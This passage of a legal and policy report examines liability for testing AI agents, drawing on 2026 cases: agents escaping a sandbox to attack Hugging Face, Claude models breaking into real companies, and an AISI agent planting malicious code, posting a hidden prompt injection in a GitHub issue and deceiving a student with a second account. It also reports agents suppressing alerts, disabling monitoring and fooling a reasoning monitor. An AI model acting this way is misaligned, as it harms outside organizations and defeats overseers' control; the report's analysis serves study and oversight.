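Another part of the definition fits agent tests less well. The researcher must use what she learns mainly to make the kind of device or online service she accessed safer, or to protect the people who use it. (HackerOne has adopted the same wording.) The tester wants to learn about an AI assistant, but one of the computers she accesses is a hotel's booking system. She could argue that hotel guests who use assistants will benefit, and a prosecutor might well accept that. Still, the definition most naturally describes a researcher who tests the same kind of computer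 she enters.

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the Department for more guidance on AI. The uncertainty is probably greatest for research into problems such as biased or dangerous answers, which are harder to describe as security flaws than an injection that makes an assistant leak someone's email.

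Whatever the policy covers, a district attorney in California could still bring charges under CDAFA, and the hotel could still sue. The table shows which legal risks would remain for the tester in the email example under each kind of protection.

| Protection | Who gives it | Who could still act against the tester |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to sue | The developer | Prosecutors, the mail host, the hotel and the client |
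| Authorization to test the assistant | The developer | The mail host, the hotel and the client, and prosecutors over access to the host's or hotel's computers |
| The 2022 charging policy | The Justice Department | State prosecutors and anyone with a civil claim |
| Written permission to test the booking site | The hotel | The developer, the mail host and the client, over their own systems and messages |

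### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through software supplied by other companies. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, founded Cathedral earlier that year. The agents were carrying out the attack, not being tested. Cathedral still needed permission for every system they entered. If the agents were its tools, as the Ninth Circuit regarded Perplexity's Assistant, then Cathedral itself accessed those systems.

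Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under the company's vulnerability disclosure program. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in through ordinary business software for sales, administration, HR and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The software suppliers and the specific flaws have not been named publicly.

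Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that draws on *Washington Post* reporting. The systems held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, or the model's code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

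The two companies also describe the test differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers'. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours after the earlier attempts failed.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully complying with its bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practices for security research and kept its data access to an absolute minimum. The published accounts don't identify which rules Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the logs.

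The argument might be over two of Anthropic's written rules. Anthropic tells testers to go no further than they must to prove that a flaw exists. Salary details and internal Slack messages seem like more than that proof required, though Cathedral could answer that it had to see a sample to know what the flaw exposed. Anthropic also forbids testers to describe a flaw to outsiders without its written permission. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and whether Anthropic had agreed to that is not public.

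A more basic problem is that Cathedral may never have had permission to go through the suppliers' systems. If the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* governed the test, Anthropic probably never gave that permission, because the policy excludes service providers. If only the May bounty rules applied, whether Anthropic gave it depends on the list of systems that accompanied them. Either way, Anthropic could not have given permission on the suppliers' behalf.

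The suppliers might therefore have claims of their own, depending on whose computers the agents entered and how. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Investigating and responding to such an intrusion could easily cost a supplier more than the CFAA's $5,000 threshold. Anthropic's employees, whose pay the agents could see, hadn't agreed to the test either. The news coverage mentions no lawsuit by any of them.

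Cathedral also had commercial reasons to run and publicize the test. It sells security tools to companies and government agencies, and Tangermann reports that investors had already valued it at $1.4 billion. Acting for commercial advantage can raise the maximum penalty under the CFAA and would make a claim to disinterested research less persuasive, though it doesn't show bad faith.

The findings were still valuable. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. In Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), he calls the risk of connecting outside applications to a company's systems an enormous problem for everyone. A real attacker would have no reason to stop where Anthropic's permission ended, and a test that stopped there would have missed the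 way in. Cathedral would also have needed the suppliers' permission to include their software lawfully, and none of the published accounts mentions that it asked.

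## Agent tests that reached real organizations in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. Unlike Cathedral, they had not set out to enter a real company's systems. The tests measured how well a model can break into computers, which developers want to know before they release it. To find out, they give the model practice targets and switch off the filters that normally block hacking. The organizations' own reports are the main evidence of what happened, and they also record what staff intended and knew, which a court would ask about.

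### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the largest case on July 21. It had been running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. So that they could install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that fetched packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server and reached the internet starting on July 8.

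The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their exercises. They got in with login credentials that its users had left exposed online, then used weaknesses in the company's own systems to gain more access. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging.

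The agents stored attack files and credentials in an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the internet, and launched part of the attack from it. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The test affected Hugging Face and customers of at least two other companies, none of whom had agreed to it.

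Published accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because some cover the whole campaign and others only the time the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives about four and a half days. Hugging Face's reconstruction, excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, but puts the time inside its infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days". OpenAI likewise dates the break-in to July 11–13.

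Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system of unknown origin, which the company had reported to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about other agent activity inside its network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. A company in Hugging Face's position can't tell a stray test from a crime, so it had no reason to wait before reporting the intrusion.

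### Why 700 agents joined in

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

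Many of these agents had an impossible task because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as a correct answer. But they believed an automated scorer would read their logs and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer and thought Hugging Face was a likely place to find it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on that check. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but they joined it anyway, partly because they thought the research would help the other agents.

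The investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information. Fortune (2026) gives that period as July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the logs it read date from July 7 or later. The review did not cover how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings.

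The account of those warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the server's manufacturer. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

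OpenAI had little to gain by publishing this, which makes it more believable. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, but no one outside the company has confirmed who knew what.

### Anthropic's simulations with a live connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

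Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between it and Irregular, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't set a scope, meaning a list of the systems the test could touch and the actions it could take.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. According to Anthropic's longer assessment in September, the model also deleted records. Deleting records, unlike copying them, can count as damage under the CFAA.

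In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the company's database. The model had no prior information about the company. As in *Morris*, the code's author, here an AI model, didn't choose which computers would run it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. Those firms had agreed to run suspicious code, but they hadn't agreed to let its author log in to a database.

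An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real. Anthropic reran the end of the run many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of them. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

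The affected organizations do not seem to have noticed the incidents. The two that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had detected nothing, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Notifying the victims was plainly right, but it also gave them the facts they would need for a lawsuit.

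### The AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to escape. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

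The attempt mentioned earlier to get malicious code into a real software project began with a mistaken inference. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent connected a developer's email address with a domain name it had seen in the test environment, and concluded that infecting his projects would give it control of the practice target. It submitted the code to one project on GitHub and, in another, posted an issue containing a hidden instruction for the developer's own AI coding agent. The hidden instruction was an indirect prompt injection against someone outside the test, and because the issue was public, other people's agents might also have read it.

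Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the developer. The agent argued with him in public, then used a second fake account to back up its argument. Demir began to doubt his judgment, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was harmful. The developer rejected it. GitHub later suspended the fake accounts that Reuters had identified, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

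AISI found out separately on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, contacted GitHub and others affected, and published its account on August 4. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

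The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests took place between July 25 and 28, after Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on July 23 and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

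### What the causes have in common

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made different mistakes about the internet, but each gave agents a task they couldn't complete as intended, or believed they couldn't.

| Test | How agents reached the internet | What staff intended | What was wrong with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through a flaw in a permitted package server | No direct internet access | Many exercises had no solution |
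| Anthropic and Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | No internet access | In several cases the practice target was unreachable |
| AISI | Through a connection AISI had allowed | Access for downloading tools | Some runs used the wrong prompt, so the intended solution seemed not to exist |

When an exercise was broken, these agents couldn't ask the organizer, as a person would, and kept looking for another way through. Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with one change, a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Broken tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

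The agents also explained away signs that their targets were real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. In replays, stronger hints made it more likely to mention that the target might be real but barely changed what it did. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route for uploading the package, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

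Reminders about scope quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The replays all came from a single run and an AI model graded the results, so the drop matters more than the exact percentages.

### Autonomous acts or human negligence?

Anthropic changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, attributes the incidents to both weak operational security and the models' behavior. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted relying on Claude's stated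 beliefs.

Some outside commentators put more weight on the people involved. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, says the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports its analysts' view that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. But Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, was more struck by the AISI agent's conduct. He told Reuters that it had gone beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

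Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive a developer, but they could not have reached either one without an internet connection. The law doesn't divide blame between a person and a model. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, and if other courts do the same, a court applying the CFAA would consider what the people running the tests intended and knew, not Mythos 5's recklessness.

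The more independently the agents acted, the stronger the testers' case on intent. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to break into practice machines, and tried to keep them away from everything else or believed they had. It would be hard to show that either company intentionally accessed the victims' computers, which 1030(a)(2)(C) requires. AISI meant its agents to use the internet, so a claimant would have a slightly stronger argument, but intending agents to download tools is very different from intending them to attack a stranger's project.

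The CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access, so a badly sealed sandbox is not enough to prove it. An ordinary negligence claim has no such requirement, which helps explain why later lawsuits have focused on inadequate safeguards. In a negligence claim, the most damaging fact for OpenAI is probably the decision on June 27 to let the run continue. OpenAI can answer that it later shut down the server and fixed the known flaws, and that the agents escaped through a new one. Anthropic's best answer is that it didn't know the connection was open, though that answer would be much weaker if the same thing happened again. Anthropic also concedes that checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs would have helped.

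The models' written reasoning could still become evidence against people. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Nobody at Anthropic seems to have read this until months of logs were reviewed, so it is weak evidence of what staff knew. If an employee had been watching and let the run continue, the line would help prove that she knew of the danger. Automated monitoring may not settle what staff knew either. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning on this run, the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated.

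### How far this applies to prompt-injection tests

The tester in the email example asks an assistant to summarize her mail, whereas the agents in these incidents were told to break into something, ran without their usual safeguards and, in Anthropic's cases, worked for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. Their figures can't be used to estimate the tester's risk. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12 runs of two hard exercises with open internet access, while Anthropic's first review covered a much broader collection of tests and found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

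Some of the mistakes didn't involve hacking, and a tester could easily make them too. If she invents a hotel for her planted instruction and a real hotel has that name, her agent may go to the real one, as Opus 4.7 did. If she builds a mock booking site and it crashes, the agent may look for another site. Telling the agent that everything is simulated could increase the risk, because the agent may then ignore signs that it has reached a real business.

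An independent tester would also be less likely to find out about such an incident. Anthropic had kept its logs and used AI models to search them, but its first search missed the January incident. An independent tester may have less detailed logs and may first hear about the problem from the hotel.

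## Lawsuits and enforcement after the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led to two lawsuits against OpenAI in California's state courts, one from a small nonprofit in September and one from the state in November. Neither plaintiff sued as the owner of a computer that the agents had entered, so both needed legal theories available to someone other than the victim. Only some of those theories could apply to an ordinary tester. Both complaints contain only allegations, and OpenAI disputes them.

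### A nonprofit sues under the hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length, describes three alleged violations of CDAFA, California's computer-crime statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused others to do so, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant". The agents allegedly uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials, so the third allegation is less novel than it would be if it concerned a planted sentence.

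LASST has a stronger argument about who caused the access than Amazon had against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity's customers had accessed Amazon, but OpenAI's own staff set these agents to work, so OpenAI can't attribute the access to a customer. A California court also doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute.

Knowledge is harder to prove. LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In its complaint, LASST cites the agents' earlier escape onto the internet and OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after it shut down the compromised package server. On those facts OpenAI had good reason to expect another escape, but CDAFA requires the defendant to act *knowingly*. LASST could answer that a company that restarts the same kind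 of test so soon knows well enough what its agents will do. OpenAI could answer that it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The alleged facts better support a finding that OpenAI knew of a serious risk than a finding that it acted knowingly.

LASST also has to show that it has standing to sue. CDAFA gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and LASST owned none of it. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use that law to sue over a practice that violates another statute, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack.

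LASST's basis for suing OpenAI has some precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of the insurer's policies. But the court required that such work respond to a threat to the organization's existing mission and not be preparation for the lawsuit. Because LASST is a legal organization, OpenAI will presumably ask how separate the briefings were from the suit. It may also ask whether the attack threatened LASST's mission or only added to its work.

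LASST isn't seeking damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. It asks for attorneys' fees and an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization, either directly or through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Most of that is already illegal, but an order would let a judge hold OpenAI in contempt for violating it. The word "knowingly" would limit the order's effect. If OpenAI is right that it didn't know where its agents were going in July, the attack wouldn't have violated such an order.

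OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". Hugging Face would normally have until July 2028 to sue under the CFAA and until July 2029 under CDAFA. It could ask for damages, and nobody would question its right to sue.

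### The defense that California has abolished

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot use the argument that the agents attacked Hugging Face on their own as a defense against LASST. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily includes a language model with a browser.

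In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the legislature was barring. As an example of a failed attempt, it cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that wasn't available. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

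The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved, even evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. As enacted, the section leaves defendants every other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets them show that others were partly at fault. The committee had also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" in a client commentary. That description seems right, though it doesn't bind courts.

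The forbidden argument and the permitted ones can rest on the same facts. Suppose the assistant in the email example goes to the hotel's site to cancel the tester's booking and also opens another guest's. If the hotel sues in California, the tester can't argue that she isn't responsible because the assistant acted by itself. She can argue that nothing in her earlier tests made it foreseeable, or that she never knowingly caused it. In a negligence claim, she could add that the hotel was careless to let one guest's login open another guest's booking. A judge would have to let her describe the assistant's independent behavior to support the permitted arguments, but disregard it as a basis for the forbidden one.

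LASST may have trouble invoking the section. It covers AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is the staff time it chose to spend after agents had attacked someone else. OpenAI could argue that the section protects Hugging Face but not LASST. Even if OpenAI won that point, it might not help much, because the autonomy defense had done so badly before California banned it.

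### California's public nuisance claim

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about the attack and contended that the company had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the agents escaped from an internal test. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

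Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), his two main claims are that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company deceived people about how safely it tests.

A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with the rights or comfort of a considerable number of people, with polluted rivers and blocked roads as traditional examples. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to fix it. The claim suits the state because it avoids the hardest question under the hacking statutes, which is whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers or knew that the agents would.

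California Attorney General Bonta relies heavily on foreseeability in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out the safeguards it puts in its public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

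Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents in the complaint, including ones involving RubyGems (a code repository), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Stanciuc describes several of them as earlier than the Hugging Face attack, but Bonta says OpenAI and others identified such attacks only after it. An escape that OpenAI discovered months late is good evidence that its monitoring was poor, but much weaker evidence that it knew in July what its agents were likely to do. The figure would help the state most if OpenAI had noticed many of the escapes before July.

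Nuisance law can extend this far, though OpenAI can argue that it shouldn't. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. That decision helps Bonta because it concerned past conduct and depended partly on what the companies knew. But the cases differ in how many people were already affected. Lead paint was on the walls of a great many houses, while OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, according to Stanciuc. Everyone else has so far faced only a risk.

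The deception claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is more conventional. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state can try to prove this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its records, without showing who accessed what. Boone notes that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

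California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, disgorgement (surrender of profits) and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far higher because ChatGPT has so many users. The injunction could matter more than the money if it dictates how OpenAI runs its tests.

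Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta says in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

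Pusateri has a point about other labs, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed incidents. The argument is stronger on fairness than on liability, because another company's escapes don't excuse OpenAI's and might even show that the danger was well known. In any case, four other nonprofits, whose lawyers include Whitmer, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an AI model's false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents.

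### What the executive order changes

On June 2, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the president signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It names the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes. It specifically includes people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

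The order makes no new conduct criminal. A president can't amend the CFAA, and the word "illegally" means prosecutors still need a violation of existing law. The order also doesn't create rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to demand a prosecution.

The order makes prosecutors more likely to look at a case in which an agent entered somebody's computer. Section 4 makes no exception for security researchers, which might worry them, but it doesn't withdraw the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research, and its heading refers to "Criminal Actors". Other parts of the order encourage using AI to find security flaws, including through a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for them. A prosecutor could follow both documents by leaving careful researchers alone and giving priority to cases against everyone else. The tester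 most at risk is one whose work doesn't quite meet the policy's definition of good faith.

### Whose intent counts when an agent picks the target?

Bonta describes a company that stripped the safeguards from dangerous models and ran them in an environment they could escape. A federal prosecutor could argue that the same facts show recklessness under 1030(a)(5)(B), the CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

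That part of the case against OpenAI would be reasonably strong, given the warnings its staff received in June and early July. The missing safeguards would be weaker evidence, because testing the worst a model can do requires switching them off, and this endangers nobody outside the sandbox if it is properly sealed. The prosecutor would also have to show damage to Hugging Face's data or systems, and copying its files would probably not be enough.

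The argument is much weaker on access, which must be *intentional* even when the damage is only reckless. Congress changed the CFAA's access requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and a Senate committee explained that the change was meant to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

Somebody must therefore have intended to enter Hugging Face, and the agents are the only obvious candidates, because the staff who started the run intended only to attack practice machines. The agents' written reasoning shows that they chose the target and recognized that it was out of scope. If they had been employees acting for OpenAI, a court could have attributed their intent to the company. But the Ninth Circuit considers an agent a tool, and a court that treated software as an employee would be making new law in a criminal case, where doubts favor the defendant.

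A prosecutor might instead argue deliberate ignorance. Courts can treat a person as knowing something if she strongly suspected it and purposely avoided finding out. This may not satisfy a statute that requires intent, and OpenAI's responders did investigate their alarms, even if they drew the wrong conclusions. The case would be far stronger against an employee who saw that an agent had entered a real company's systems and left it running, because she would have chosen to let the access continue.

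The recklessness theory, under 1030(a)(5)(B), could make some prompt-injection testers easier to convict than OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a tester emails a stranger an instruction that tells his agent to send her his latest messages, and the agent also deletes several of them. She meant the agent to open a mailbox she had no permission to use. If a court attributes the agent's access to her, the remaining dispute is whether she knew the agent might delete something.

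The tester with a hotel login faces less legal risk. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers access "without authorization" but, unlike 1030(a)(2)(C), doesn't mention exceeding authorized access. If she plants an instruction telling the agent to open another guest's booking and the agent also alters the booking, she could argue that she was authorized to use the site and only exceeded that authorization. That might defeat the damage charge, but it would leave her exposed to liability under 1030(a)(2)(C).

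### Claims that could reach a small tester

University groups and independent testers have much less money than OpenAI and make fewer public promises, which protects them from some of these claims but not others. The table's assessment is rough because none of the 2026 suits described here is against a small tester.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Could it reach a university group or a lone tester? |
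|---|---|---|
| CDAFA violation | The owner or lessee of the computer or data | Yes, if the tester knowingly caused the access |
| Negligence | A person or company that the test harmed | Yes, if the tester was careless |
| CFAA crime | Federal prosecutors | Yes, if the tester intended the access, though the 2022 policy protects good-faith research |
| Unlawful business practice | The state, or someone who lost money or property | Only if the testing counts as a business practice |
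| Deception | The state, or someone who lost money or property | Only if the tester misled people in the course of business |
| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | Unlikely, unless the test affects a great many people |

Section 1714.46 would apply to a lone tester in a civil case, even if she tested someone else's agent, because it covers people who "used" an AI as well as those who developed it. She might have more trouble than OpenAI supporting the defenses that remain, because she needs logs to show what was foreseeable and may have kept very few.

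Universities have some protection from the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have held that it doesn't apply to public bodies such as the University of California, and a private university's unpaid research isn't obviously a business practice. A small security firm that charges for red-teaming has less protection. If its website promises that every test is "fully isolated" and an agent escapes, the state could bring a deception claim much like the one it has brought against OpenAI. Penalties of $2,500 per violation would be much harder for a five-person firm to absorb than for OpenAI.

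LASST's theory of standing could matter even more to such firms. Until now, a tester whose agent strayed into a hotel's systems could apologize, help with repairs and hope the hotel would let the matter drop. If a court accepts that a nonprofit can sue because its staff spent time responding to an attack on someone else, the tester could still face a lawsuit even if the hotel forgave it.

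## Keeping tests inside owned or simulated systems

The surest way to avoid legal claims from a hotel, a mail host or a client is to leave them out of the test. Researchers can do this by using simulated tools, copies of websites, or real computers they control and can wipe afterward. Tests that more closely resemble a real product tend to involve more outside companies.

### Simulated tools and invented data

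*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment in which the agent appears to have a mailbox, a calendar, a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel agency. All of these are data inside a Python program. When the agent sends an email, the program changes its own records and no message leaves the tester's computer. The researchers wrote the contents of these accounts by hand or generated them with language models and checked the output.

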